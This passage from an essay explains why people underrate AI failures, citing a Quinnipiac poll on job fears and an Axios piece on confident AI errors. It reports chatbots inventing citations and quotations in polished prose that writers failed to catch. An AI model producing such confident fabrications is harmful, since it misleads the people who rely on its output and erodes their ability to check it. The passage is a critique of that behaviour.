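Some failures never affect most users, or affect them without their noticing. Most people were not tagged in Grok's posts or cited in a false brief, and a leak changes nothing on the screen. People may also accept that a danger exists but assume that it will affect someone else. In Quinnipiac's March poll, 70% of respondents expected AI to reduce the number of jobs, but only 30% of workers worried that it would make their own job obsolete. People could likewise believe the news about invented citations and still assume that their own chatbot will not give them any.

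Better models may strengthen this. Axios' *AI is still getting things wrong, more confidently than ever* argues that plausible errors in polished prose are harder to catch than obvious ones, and that people may stop checking once AI is right often enough. Its examples include a book about AI and truth that contained invented or misattributed quotations, and a reporter on AI who lost a job after publishing such quotations. Both writers must have known that chatbots make things up, but they did not recognise it when it happened to them.
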